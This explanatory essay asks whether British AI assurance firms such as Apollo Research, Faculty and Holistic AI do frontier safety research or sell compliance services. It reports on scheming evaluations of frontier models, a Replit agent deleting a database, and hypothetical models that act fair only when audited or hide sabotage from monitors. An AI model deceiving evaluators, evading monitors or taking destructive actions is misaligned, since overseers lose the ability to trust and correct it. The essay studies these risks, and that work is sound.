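# Whether British AI assurance firms produce frontier safety research or compliance services

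## What AI assurance is, what frontier safety research is, and which firms are in question

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. A bank needs it to find out whether its lending model treats applicants fairly, and a company needs it before releasing a chatbot to millions of people. Many organisations do this work in-house, while others pay an outside firm. Britain has a lot of these firms, centred on London.

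Some observers count those firms as part of the AI safety research field, alongside university groups and the safety teams inside AI companies. Others think they sell regulatory paperwork under a safety label. Both sides can name real firms that fit their view, because "assurance" covers everything from testing whether the most capable models deceive their developers to helping a personnel department fill in a risk register.

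### What assurance covers

The definition comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which used it in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the first government survey of the UK assurance market. DSIT led on AI policy until July 2026, when the government announced that it would divide the department's functions among other ministries (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests the most capable models, moves to the Cabinet Office under the same plan.

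DSIT sorts what suppliers sell into two groups. The first is advice, training and procedural services, along with the tools that support them. A consultant might draft a company's AI policy, teach its staff to carry out risk assessments, and set up an approval step that every new system must pass before launch. None of this requires running the AI system. The second group is technical tools for assessing the system itself, such as software that measures its error rate or checks its decisions for bias. This group also includes red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. DSIT thought accreditation might one day form a third group, but in 2024 it found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK.

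In DSIT's industry survey, 94% of business leaders were familiar with compliance audits, but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming.

Whether a firm sells advisory or technical products is a weak guide to whether it does compliance work or research. A client may run bias-testing software only because a law, such as New York's on bias audits, requires a number. Conversely, a purely procedural service, such as rules on who inside a company may switch on a model with dangerous abilities, can bear directly on a severe risk.

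*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) adopts an earlier definition that explicitly includes compliance. It defines assurance as evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's life, how far the system meets three requirements. The system should do everything its makers say it will do and nothing it should not; fit established ethical principles and the values of the organisation using it; and be legal and suitable for the setting in which people use it. On this definition, a firm that sells compliance services is still doing assurance. The accusation of relabelling, meaning the presentation of governance or compliance work as safety research, therefore applies only to a firm that claims to do safety research.

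The phrase "nothing it should not" covers a photo-sorting program that mislabels people and, in principle, scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Firms that do very different work can therefore all correctly call it "assurance".

Developers and the organisations that deploy AI systems can assess those systems themselves. Third-party assurance is assessment by a firm that neither built nor deploys the system. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. The firms in question do third-party work, though some also build AI.

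### The size of the market

DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Only 84 were specialised, meaning that assurance was part of their core offering. The largest group was 225 AI developers, followed by 182 diversified firms and 33 organisations that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. More than four-fifths of the firms therefore had some other main business. A 2023 study had found just 17 specialised firms, and DSIT interprets the rise to 84 as rapid growth. Some of the rise probably is growth, but because the figures come from separate studies, a change in how researchers counted firms could account for part of it.

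Together, these suppliers generated an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added. The specialised firms contributed £0.36 billion of that, an average of just over £4 million each. Gross value added is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys to produce it. If an assurance firm has revenue of £1 million and spends £300,000 on cloud computing, office costs and subcontractors, its gross value added is £700,000, most of which goes on wages and profit.

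People often confuse revenue with gross value added. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the chartered accountants' professional body, describes the £1 billion as revenue. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, from the consultancy that made the estimate, correctly describes it as assurance's contribution to the UK economy. The two measures can differ widely. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the whole British AI sector's revenue at £23.9 billion and its gross value added at £11.8 billion. At the same ratio, assurance suppliers' revenue would be about £2 billion. That is a loose guess and likely too high, because assurance is mostly skilled labour and probably buys in less than AI development does.

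About 12,572 people worked in the market, and DSIT places 96% of them in specialised firms and AI developers. That leaves around 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, or two to three each. This looks low for a group that presumably includes the big accountancy firms, so the breakdown may be unreliable. The location figures are also rough. They place between 47% and 69% of suppliers in London, with smaller clusters in the South East, Scotland and the North West.

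DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) refers to "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". DSIT attributes this figure to its own 2024 analysis, which also produced the 524, so the difference does not show that the market shrank. The minister's foreword to the same roadmap repeats the 524. The main text of the 2024 survey does not give the 161, and no combination of its four categories adds up to it. Judging from the wording, the most likely explanation is that 524 covers every firm supplying the British market, including foreign ones, while 161 covers only those based in the UK: the 84 specialised firms, which DSIT does call UK-based, and 77 others.

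No newer count seems to have replaced either of them. *One year on* (2026), in which the trade association techUK advertised a September 2026 meeting on the roadmap's first year, still gave the 2024 figures for value and staff. The closest recent data cover AI security, a related trade that protects models from manipulation, theft and misuse. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that the number of British AI security providers rose from 66 in a 2025 study to 111 in a 2026 one. Some red-teaming firms would appear in both trades, so assurance may have grown too, though these figures don't measure it.

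The minister wrote in DSIT's roadmap that third-party firms make up "a relatively small portion" of the assurance market, but gave no number. This may be the most useful remark in these documents for the dispute over research and compliance, because it means the headline figures mostly describe other companies.

### A test for frontier safety research

DSIT's 2024 survey defines assurance carefully but does not define frontier safety research. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier safety research is work that yields new, checkable knowledge about severe risks from those models, such as deception, loss of human control, or abilities that would help someone build a weapon. This definition has three conditions, and a piece of work must meet all of them.

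1. **The work concerns frontier models.** "Concerns" is looser than "runs on". An experiment on a small model qualifies if its purpose is to learn something about the large ones. The date of the work decides what was frontier: OpenAI's o1 model qualified in 2024 and would not now.
2. **It addresses severe risks that grow with capability.** These are dangers that get worse as models get better at planning, persuading or writing code, even if nobody uses them more widely.
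3. **It yields a result or method that others can check or use.** "Others" means people besides the firm and its client.

The conditions classify work without ranking its value. An auditor who stops a hospital from relying on a faulty diagnostic model may have saved lives, even though that work does not meet the first two conditions.

A published experiment showing that a leading model lies to its developers counts as frontier safety research, but a certificate that a retailer's stock-forecasting system meets a management standard does not. Three less obvious cases help clarify the definition.

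The first example, a bias audit of a leading chatbot, is useful assurance but not frontier safety research. The auditor gives the chatbot several thousand CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, asks it to score them, and compares the average scores. The chatbot is a frontier model, and anyone can check the result if the auditor publishes the data, but the audit does not address a severe risk that grows with capability. Biased scoring may do more harm as employers hand more decisions to better chatbots, but that increase comes from wider use. More capable models have no general tendency to be more biased, whereas a more capable scheming model is, other things being equal, better at hiding its scheming. The audit would count as frontier safety research if it found that the chatbot scored fairly only when it recognised an audit, because that finding would be about deception.

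A confidential evaluation before release is harder to classify. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers sometimes hire an outside firm to run one on a model the public has not yet seen. In 2024, Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies scheming, tested o1 for OpenAI in this way. Such work concerns a frontier model and can address the gravest risks. If the report stays private, however, outsiders can't check it or build on it, and the work is a service to a client, however skilled. It becomes research to the extent that the findings or methods are published. A summary published without the method falls in between, because other people can act on it but have to take it on trust. The same job can also be both a private service and a source of public knowledge, as Apollo's 2024 record suggests. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists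 the o1 test next to the publication of what Apollo calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning in pursuit of a goal that they pick up from the material they are given.

Another category is new tools for documenting a model's risks, of which Bailo is an ordinary example. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, built it as a central store for machine-learning models and their "model cards", short standard descriptions of what each model is for and how well it works. Karner and colleagues describe how each card goes through a technical review and then a policy review. GCHQ has released the code, so anyone can use it. But Bailo is for models of every kind, and its users record risks that somebody else must already have found, so it meets only the condition on checking and use.

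A documentation template can meet all three conditions if it makes developers produce evidence, but not if it only organises existing knowledge, whatever its makers call it. In November 2026 Apollo Research proposed a template of four claims that any safety case about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A developer who tries to fill in the template has to produce evidence about a severe risk in a frontier model, and may discover that the evidence does not exist. If the template works, it meets all three conditions.

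### The firms

**Apollo Research** began in 2023 and has always concentrated on scheming. It presented at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that year, and by its own account had run evaluations for all the major AI labs by 2025. It mainly researches and tests frontier models, and also advises governments on policy. More recently, it added Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents for dangerous behaviour. It is still based in London but opened an office in San Francisco in 2026. It now describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a US type of for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

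**Faculty** is the oldest and least specialised of the three main firms. It started in London in 2014 as ASI Data Science, which trained people with science doctorates for jobs in data science, and took its present name in 2019. It mostly builds AI systems for public bodies and companies, including the National Health Service. Safety testing of models, some of it for AISI, is a smaller part of its business. In DSIT's scheme, it would fit better among the AI developers or the diversified firms than among the 84 specialists. It is still based in London, and in January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy it.

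Holistic AI grew out of University College London, where its founders, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, were researchers from different disciplines. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) dates the company to 2020 and lists its headquarters as California. The company's website lists a San Francisco office first and a London office second. Holistic AI sells large organisations a software platform for tracking the AI they use. The platform's functions include finding "shadow AI" (tools that staff have adopted without telling anyone), keeping an inventory of systems, managing their risks, red-teaming them and matching them to regulations. Of the three firms, it is the closest to the critics' picture of a compliance business, although it stresses its research roots.

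Several other organisations serve as comparisons. Advai, founded in 2020, does red-teaming and assurance. Its co-founder David Sully spent over a decade working on defence and security in the British government, according to his techUK biography. Mindgard came out of Lancaster University and sells automated security testing of AI. Conjecture started in London in 2022 to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Leap Labs began with interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. BSI, the national standards body, sells an auditing service. According to DSIT, BSI staff assess a client's algorithms, models and datasets against technical standards, including one for measuring bias. Large accountancy firms such as Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC sell AI assurance as an extension of their audit and advisory work.

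"British" is a matter of degree for some of these firms. Holistic AI has moved its headquarters to the United States but kept a London office. Apollo has stayed in London and opened an office in San Francisco. Faculty has stayed where it was but has a new owner. Official surveys have the same difficulty. Seven of the 50 AI security providers that answered DSIT's questionnaire were based outside the UK. A strict rule about headquarters would exclude Holistic AI, one of the firms people most often have in mind, so the sensible reading of "British" is a firm that began in Britain and still does a good part of its work there.

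The answer depends more on an organisation's legal form than on its location. DSIT left not-for-profits, academic institutes and research organisations out of its count of 524 suppliers because they do not provide commercial services. This excluded Apollo, which was then a third-sector body, in the same year it tested o1. The official market contains little frontier safety research, in part because DSIT left out the bodies most likely to do it. People who start from the safety field will think of Apollo first and may never come across the several hundred other suppliers. A recount under the same rule would presumably include Apollo, and the industry would look slightly more like a research field even if no organisation had changed its work.

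## The view that assurance firms sell compliance under a safety label

Critics who see AI assurance as a compliance trade make four claims, each building on the one before.

1. Organisations buy assurance to protect themselves from regulators and bad publicity.
2. Assurance firms build what those buyers want.
3. The resulting work documents risks that people already understand, in ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and lending.
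4. Calling that work safety research misdescribes it, and the wrong description can draw skilled people, money and public trust away from harder problems.

Only the last claim amounts to an accusation of relabelling.

### Why organisations buy assurance

DSIT reported in 2024 that most users of AI assurance buy it to limit risks to their reputation and may not appreciate what it could do about other risks. The finding comes from the economic analysis by Frontier Economics, which drew partly on interviews with people in the market. DSIT does not say what percentage of users this describes.

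Assurance providers told British regulators much the same. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four regulators, interviewed providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Many named reputation as their customers' main reason for buying. They also noticed that foreign laws were starting to matter more, especially the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias in hiring software, and said they were not yet ready to offer assurance for British rules such as the online safety regime. Much of the compliance work that British firms sold in 2024 therefore probably concerned other countries' laws.

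DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key sectors for the specialised assurance firms. Regulators watch all three closely, and companies in them already have staff who do checks and keep records. *How are UK banks defining AI assurance?*, by DG Cities, a research consultancy that worked for DSIT, presents compliance measures as a way for banks to avoid legal and reputational risks.

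However, a company that fears bad publicity can protect its reputation by keeping records that show it took care, or by finding out that its chatbot gives dangerous advice before journalists do. Records are cheaper, but they don't stop the chatbot from giving that advice.

This matters more if regulation weakens. *Going pro?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies AI and society, suggests that market forces may also be a strong incentive to buy assurance. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* quotes the institute's reasons: a company may want to prevent the damage that "unassessed and underperforming systems" cause, win customers' trust, or signal to investors that it has reduced the risk of an expensive failure. Preventing the damage requires a system that works, but a certificate may be enough to satisfy customers and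 investors if they believe it.

Critics can also cite the survey in which 94% of business leaders knew of compliance audits and 35% knew of red-teaming. DG Cities ran it online with the polling company YouGov and questioned 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. The sample is a good size, but DG Cities' *Assuring AI* gives the survey's aim as understanding how British businesses use the terms and techniques of assurance. Respondents who knew a term had not necessarily bought the service.

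The full results also support the critics less than that pair of numbers does alone. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports that 94% of the leaders knew of performance testing too, which is a technical method. Only 61% knew of conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets set requirements. Just 37% knew of model cards, about the same share as knew of red-teaming. The leaders knew old business terms better than new ones, whether or not the terms related to compliance.

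The critics have better evidence in the same survey, where only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with British rules. That leaves many possible customers for compliance help.

The survey and its 30 accompanying interviews cannot describe the buyers who matter most for frontier safety research. The interviews were with leaders in self-driving vehicles, finance and recruitment. The few companies that build frontier models, and that hire Apollo Research to test them for scheming, are a separate market with different concerns. Defence is another partial exception. Imperial College London lists the adoption of AI in defence and security among the purposes the government sees for third-party assurance, alongside legal compliance. An army has strong reasons to find out whether a system works in the field, regardless of a regulator's opinion.

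For banks, drug companies and similar customers, then, the critics are probably right about motives, although most of the evidence is second-hand.

### What Holistic AI sells

Holistic AI is the best example of a firm building what such customers want. Its menu follows the laws and standards that a large company may have to meet, or may want to say that it meets:

- The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Holistic AI sells "readiness" for it.
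- New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation manages its AI.
- The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and handling the risks of AI.

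The New York audit shows how narrow such a product can be. Suppose a hiring tool puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.75, and makes similar calculations for race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum score.

Holistic AI's *Audits*, a case study that the government published in September 2023, describes the four stages of the company's broader audits. Staff first give the client's system a risk level, based on the kind of AI and where the client uses it. They then assess it for whichever of five risks the client chooses: bias, leaks of private data, poor performance, failure under attack or changed conditions, and decisions that nobody can explain. Next they recommend fixes. Finally, they declare that the system conforms to particular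 standards, practices or regulations, sometimes on condition that the client completes outstanding fixes.

The case study cites New York's law and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, as signs that audits are becoming a legal requirement. It adds that audits can also catch harms early, a benefit separate from compliance.

A companion case study, Holistic AI's *Governance, Risk and Compliance Platform*, describes software that rates each of a company's AI systems red, amber or green. Clients can supply datasets for bias tests, but many of the ratings are based on what their staff report about documentation, training and safeguards. Holistic AI acknowledges that accurate ratings depend on accurate answers, which people without a technical background may struggle to give.

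All this fits the critics' description. An audit may reveal to a bank that its lending model is biased, but bias in lending models is a familiar problem. Neither case study mentions deception, loss of control or dangerous capabilities, and there is little reason to mention them when assessing a tool that ranks CVs. The company has since extended its platform to generative AI and agents, and its researchers publish papers, but those papers are separate from what customers buy.

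One firm cannot represent a whole trade, least of all the firm that best fits the critics' description, but there is some wider evidence. The DRCF found that many providers used the EU AI Act and the NIST framework to shape their services. Regulators also encourage firms in this direction, and a young company that needs steady income has strong reason to follow. *AI Assurance* (DRCF, 2025) identifies openings for outside assessors in each member's field. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, looks for evidence of external audits when it inspects an organisation, and has asked some developers to commission one. Ofcom, which enforces the online safety rules, recommends that online services consider outside assessments of their risks.

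The providers who spoke to the DRCF thought that assurance became a checkbox exercise when standards had no enforceable regulation behind them, not because compliance work is inherently empty. They have an obvious interest in saying this, since stricter rules would bring them customers, but the point is reasonable because a client with no fear of enforcement has less reason to pay for a thorough check.

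### Where the charge of relabelling comes from

The critics' terms, such as "ethics-washing", come from "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. Ethics-washing means professing ethical principles without acting on them. Critics usually direct this charge at technology companies that publish principles or set up ethics boards, rather than at the firms that check their systems.

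The criticism of audit-washing applies more directly to assurance firms. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, used the term for inadequate and ill-defined audits that hide problematic or illegal uses of AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices*, the think tank considered poor audits meaningless at best, and thought that at worst they could distract from the harms they were supposed to prevent, or even excuse them. The charge of relabelling differs from this complaint about bad audits passing for good ones, because it would apply even to an excellent audit presented as research.

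*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), which catalogues 438 individuals and 189 organisations in the auditing field, gives the think tank's worry some support. It argues that because the field lacks clear definitions and widely used standards, outsiders can't easily verify claims that an AI product has been audited, and such claims may make bias and harm worse.

Safetywashing is the closest term for this charge, and writers have used it in two senses. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) uses the word, which was already in circulation, to accuse AI companies of exaggerating their commitment to safety. One tactic Vaintrob lists is confusing safety with other qualities that people want from AI, such as freedom from bias. Critics accuse assurance firms of nearly the same thing, but Vaintrob was writing about the companies that develop AI.

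*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word mainly to mean presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. The researchers combined the results of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score per model, then measured how closely the models' results on safety benchmarks tracked that score. For MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%; the researchers treat anything under 40% as low. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" result by training a larger model. Auditing hiring software doesn't make any model more capable, so the finding is not evidence against compliance vendors, despite the paper's title.

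None of these writers singled out British assurance firms, and nobody seems to have published the full charge against them. That charge combines Vaintrob's complaint about the word "safety" with older complaints about audits.

### What a wrong label could cost

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, points out that a discipline's boundaries affect which researchers people regard as experts and include in political discussions. For example, if officials treat every assurance firm as an AI safety organisation, a minister who wants advice on whether AI systems might escape human control may hear from an expert in hiring software who knows nothing about scheming.

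Public trust is probably most at risk. DSIT held focus groups with 35 members of the public and found that people did not always want to understand assurance in depth. They relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. The sample was small, but the finding is unsurprising. People who judge by a mark can easily mistake a check of one risk for a check of all of them.

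The argument that these firms divert money from safety research is weaker, because a bank that pays for an audit of its lending model would not otherwise have given the fee to researchers studying deception. Grants are easier to divert, since funders choose among applicants partly by how they describe themselves. In 2025, for example, DSIT set aside £11 million for new ways of assuring high-capability AI systems, and a compliance vendor that presents its work persuasively as safety might compete with a laboratory for such a fund.

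Assurance providers told DSIT that they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills. DSIT expects the work to need a mix of machine learning, law, governance and knowledge of standards. Some of the machine-learning specialists could presumably do frontier research instead, though few of the lawyers could. Nobody seems to have measured how many people or grants a safety label has diverted from research, so this part of the critics' case remains a plausible guess.

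### Replies to the charge

Defenders of the firms can answer that many of them describe their business openly. Holistic AI calls itself "the governance backbone for enterprises deploying AI at scale", and the platform in its case study has "risk" and "compliance" in its name. The company also has a commercial reason to use the word "governance" if it wants large clients. When Houghton and King asked business leaders what to call the processes that ensure AI works as intended, 30% preferred "AI governance" and 10% "AI assurance". Among large organisations, 34% preferred "AI governance". "AI safety" was not among the named options, so we can't tell from the survey how well it would have done.

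The same company profile does not claim that Holistic AI does frontier safety research. It does mention a mission to make AI "safe and trustworthy", research roots, and tests that become industry standards, so a hurried reader could mistake the company for a safety laboratory. But promises of rigour and cutting-edge work are common in corporate advertising. If anyone has given Holistic AI a safety label, it may be the outsiders who put it in the same category as Apollo. The confusion could do just as much damage in that case, but the company would deserve less of the blame.

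A second defence is that fairness and privacy are safety matters in a broad, older sense of the word. Specialists in severe risks also use the word broadly. Ren and colleagues include bias among the areas whose safety benchmarks they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety and security audits of the leading AI developers that would cover the theft of user data and addiction to AI, as well as cyberattacks and systems that pursue the wrong goal. Two of the paper's contributors work at Apollo.

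The appeal to an older sense of "safety" is only partly right. For most of its history, safety engineering has been about accidents such as crashes, explosions and workplace injuries. A diagnostic model that misses tumours fits that tradition easily, but an unfair loan decision and a model that schemes against its developers both fit it less well, so neither side can claim the original meaning. The British government's 2023 principles for AI group safety with security and robustness, and list fairness separately. Holistic AI's case studies make the same division, with resistance to attack under safety and bias under fairness.

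A critic who reserves "safety" for catastrophic risks is taking a side in a real disagreement about which dangers deserve attention, and "safetywashing" can become a way to disparage the other side. An auditor who reduces bias or protects medical records can honestly claim to make AI safer, but that doesn't make the audit frontier safety research.

The government uses "safe" for both safety research and compliance services, so a firm that does the same is following its example. In its 2024 report, DSIT promised a self-assessment tool based on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, as well as joint research with AISI, and wrote of growing "the domestic AI safety market". Frontier Economics describes assurance as providing evidence that AI "is safe". In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT announced the £11 million fund for high-capability systems alongside plans for a professional code of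 ethics for assurance.

But DSIT was promoting the industry as well as describing it, and a broad, reassuring word suits that purpose. Its roadmap predicted that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. A firm that calls its audits safety work can fairly cite official usage as an excuse. That usage also makes the confusion harder to clear up, since a student choosing a career from these documents would have little reason to suspect that certifying a company's AI procedures and testing a model for scheming are different jobs.

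## The view that commercial income can pay for frontier safety research

A person can accept most of the critics' description of the compliance trade and still think that assurance firms are good for safety research. An audit of hiring software produces no knowledge about scheming, but the fee might help pay someone who studies it.

People who argue that commercial income can pay for frontier safety research often conflate two claims. The first is that a firm can cross-subsidise, using the surplus from a business such as compliance to pay for research that does not cover its own costs. That research need not be related to what the firm sells. The second is that selling safety tools itself teaches a firm about frontier risk, because the firm sees how its customers' AI systems fail.

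Whether a firm makes a profit and whether its work teaches it anything new about AI need separate evidence. An audit firm may make a profit by repeating similar audits that teach it nothing new about AI. A start-up that monitors AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may lose money every year even though it learns a great deal.

### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, makes the most careful case for learning from the market in his January 2026 essay *The case for AGI safety products*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or longer. He is less sure that his arguments hold for AI far beyond that level.

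He defines an AGI safety product as one that meaningfully increases the safety of such systems and also makes a profit. It should speed up safety work rather than AI in general, and it should come with a clear hypothesis about why it would still help once AGI exists. The most demanding condition is that improving the product for the customer must also improve frontier safety. A tool fails this condition if its improvements please buyers but have no bearing on severe risks.

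Hobbhahn expects five subfields to suit such products: evaluations, the monitoring and control of agents, interpretability, red-teaming, and computer security for AI. He excludes almost all theory, such as the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, because it has no clear business case and the market would push a company towards work that does. He also excludes most AI governance work. He thinks that consultants could plausibly help companies govern their AI better, but that governance is too hard to turn into a product, and that most of it belongs in non-profits or in small teams that a larger organisation shields from profit pressure.

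That exclusion matters for the British firms because some of what they sell, such as Holistic AI's inventory of a client's systems, is a governance product. Large companies do buy such products, so Hobbhahn may be too pessimistic about whether anyone can sell them. But nothing in his essay suggests that selling them teaches a firm about scheming. His argument could cover Mindgard's automated security testing, or the red-teaming part of Holistic AI's platform. For the rest of the compliance trade, a defender of the view has to argue that income from compliance work pays for separate safety research.

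Hobbhahn thinks that in some subfields, what customers will pay for is now close to what reduces extreme risks. He dates the change to late 2024, when researchers began to observe "baby versions" of failures that had existed only in theory, including in-context scheming. Ordinary users now occasionally run into these failures, as when an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. A company that wants to stop its agents from doing that wants roughly what a safety researcher wants.

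He then argues that demand will grow as AI spreads through the economy, because the people overseeing AI systems will need tools to keep those systems safe and secure. He puts IT security at about 5–10% of the size of the IT market and thinks AI safety could plausibly reach a similar share, though it might be much smaller if AI turns out to be easy to align. The most influential organisations in almost any field are companies or governments, so he wants people who care about extreme risks to run the leading safety companies. Those companies would also get real-world data that a research group would struggle to obtain. For instance, Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) invites organisations with large numbers of agent logs to become partners.

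His case for raising capital rests on automation. AI systems can increasingly write evaluations, run them and analyse the results, and more computing power lets them do more of this work. In a shorter version of the essay, Hobbhahn gives the example of an automated red-teaming system that could use extra computing power to run more attacks or search a wider range of strategies. He expected it to be possible to spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He thinks philanthropists could and should pay for some of this, but guesses that venture capital moves much faster. This argument concerns investment rather than income, and investors provide money because they expect to get more back.

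Hobbhahn gives several reasons for safety-minded people to build profitable safety tools, rather than leave them to ordinary businesses and work on problems the market ignores. Markets often need somebody to create them, and this one might take years to appear on its own. The people who understand AGI safety best mostly work in non-profits or at frontier AI companies, so a purely commercial firm would struggle to build good tools. Catastrophic risks also have to be prevented before they first occur, so a firm that only reacts to its customers' problems will act too late.

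Hobbhahn stands to gain if readers agree with him. He paired the essay with Apollo Research's (2026) announcement that it was leaving its charitable sponsor, becoming a public benefit corporation and setting up a product team with investors' money. His examples of AGI safety products include Apollo's own monitoring tools. He also sets out the weaknesses of his case in more detail than most of his critics do, and says he worries about his own reasoning.

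### Whether the lessons transfer

The argument depends on the premise that what a firm learns from today's products carries over to far more capable systems. Hobbhahn calls this premise "very load-bearing" and divides it into transfer over time and transfer between problems.

Work on current AI systems transfers to future ones only if they are similar. Hobbhahn expects AGI to come from some version of today's methods, in which developers train a large language model on huge amounts of data and then improve it by trial and error on longer and longer tasks. There may be breakthroughs in memory and learning on the job, but he doubts they will change the basic approach. Software for running evaluations depends little on a model's internal design, so it should remain useful. Monitoring tools might too, because even if nobody can read a future model's reasoning, the model will probably keep exchanging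 English text and code with other systems for some time, and a monitor can read those.

Solutions to commercial problems need to transfer to safety problems because few customers have the problem that safety researchers care about most. Only a handful of companies need to know whether a model inside an AI laboratory is scheming, while thousands want to stop a chatbot from leaking their secrets. Hobbhahn accepts that such problems often do not overlap. Where they do, sometimes both need the same method, so a team that has built a well-calibrated monitor for leaks can adapt it to look for sabotage. In other cases the ordinary solution helps directly, as access controls that stop a dishonest employee from copying files would also restrict a misaligned AI.

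He says the case for products should not convince anyone who thinks current safety research will not help with systems that can do research on their own. That includes people who think the main obstacle to safe AGI is missing theory.

Customers report only the failures they notice, which is a reason to doubt this view even if AGI looks much like today's models. If an agent deletes a database, the firm that sold the monitor will hear about it the same day and can improve its product. If a more capable agent hides its sabotage from the monitor, the customer sees a clean record and renews the contract. Market feedback is therefore likely to be weakest on deception, where frontier researchers most need it.

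*There should be more alignment-driven startups*, an essay from the American consultancy AE Studio, discusses a similar worry, that firms focused on customers will develop methods that work now but fail on stronger models. It argues that people can probably detect these failures and use them as evidence. That seems right for many methods, but it is less reassuring for a scheming detector, which raises no alarm whether it has stopped working or the model has stopped scheming. A firm can test its monitor by planting deceptive behaviour and checking whether the monitor catches it, but then the firm is learning from its own experiments rather than from its customers. Hobbhahn seems to accept some of this, since he thinks a firm still needs theory to work out which lessons will not transfer. He considered safety monitoring the most promising kind of product, but wrote in January 2026 that nobody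 had yet verified this in practice.

### Getting pulled sideways

Hobbhahn calls the main commercial danger "getting pulled sideways". A firm starts with a good safety product, finds that something related is more profitable, and gradually switches to it.

A firm that sells safety evaluations to AI developers may find that they also want capability tests and training environments, and will pay more for them. A training environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model has to build a table. Epoch AI explains that developers can use the same environment to test a model or to train it. A firm that builds tests has therefore already done much of the work of making training material, and can easily move from measuring models to making them more capable.

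In another example, a firm's safety monitors make more money as a tool for analysing what agents can do. In the last example, a firm finds that AI developers are too small a market and turns to ordinary enterprise products, with no clear argument that the lessons transfer. A British firm that did this could end up with much the same customers as Holistic AI.

Even a product that stays the same can do less for safety than its makers hope. One reader of Hobbhahn's essay, who was thinking of building safety monitors, worried that they might be tools for making AI reliable enough to sell. If companies hold back from using agents because they are unreliable, a good monitor removes that reason for holding back. Apollo's side replied that better monitoring probably does make commercial AI more useful, but is unlikely to advance the frontier, where developers already employ hundreds of people. The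 reader answered that it would still make building frontier models more profitable. Neither had figures, and the size of the effect is hard to guess.

These cases reflect a disagreement about what revenue measures. *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, an online career-advice essay, recommends trying a non-profit first. It argues that donors distort a charity's priorities slightly but usually want to improve the world, whereas customers want to improve their own lives. Mawby and Landes (2026), in *AI safety needs startups*, take the opposite view. "Revenue is a reality check," they write, and a research group without it can spend years on the wrong problem as long as it keeps persuading grantmakers. They have a point about research groups, but they also say that markets are terrible at pricing safety because companies pass risks on to everyone else. Revenue shows that a product solves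 a problem for the buyer, but it is little evidence of whether the product reduces a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

Hobbhahn fears that a firm would not notice its own drift, because there is always some argument that the profitable choice will be better for safety in the long run. One of his examples of this motivated reasoning is the cross-subsidy argument, that selling capability environments helps an organisation grow and so increases its safety budget. He accepts that this can be true, but finds it very hard to tell when it is true and when it is just convenient. Another of his readers was more optimistic, and thought founders should build whatever sells and come back a year later with the capital and staff for a safety product, though nothing would oblige them to do so.

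### An industry that Britain could lead

In July 2024, the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, published *Assuring growth*, which applied the commercial case to Britain as a whole. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) argued that people and businesses will not use AI widely unless they can trust it, so whoever sells ways to check it will have a large market. They thought Britain had a head start because it had the first and largest state AI safety institute, strong research groups, and young companies such as Mindgard, Advai and Holistic AI.

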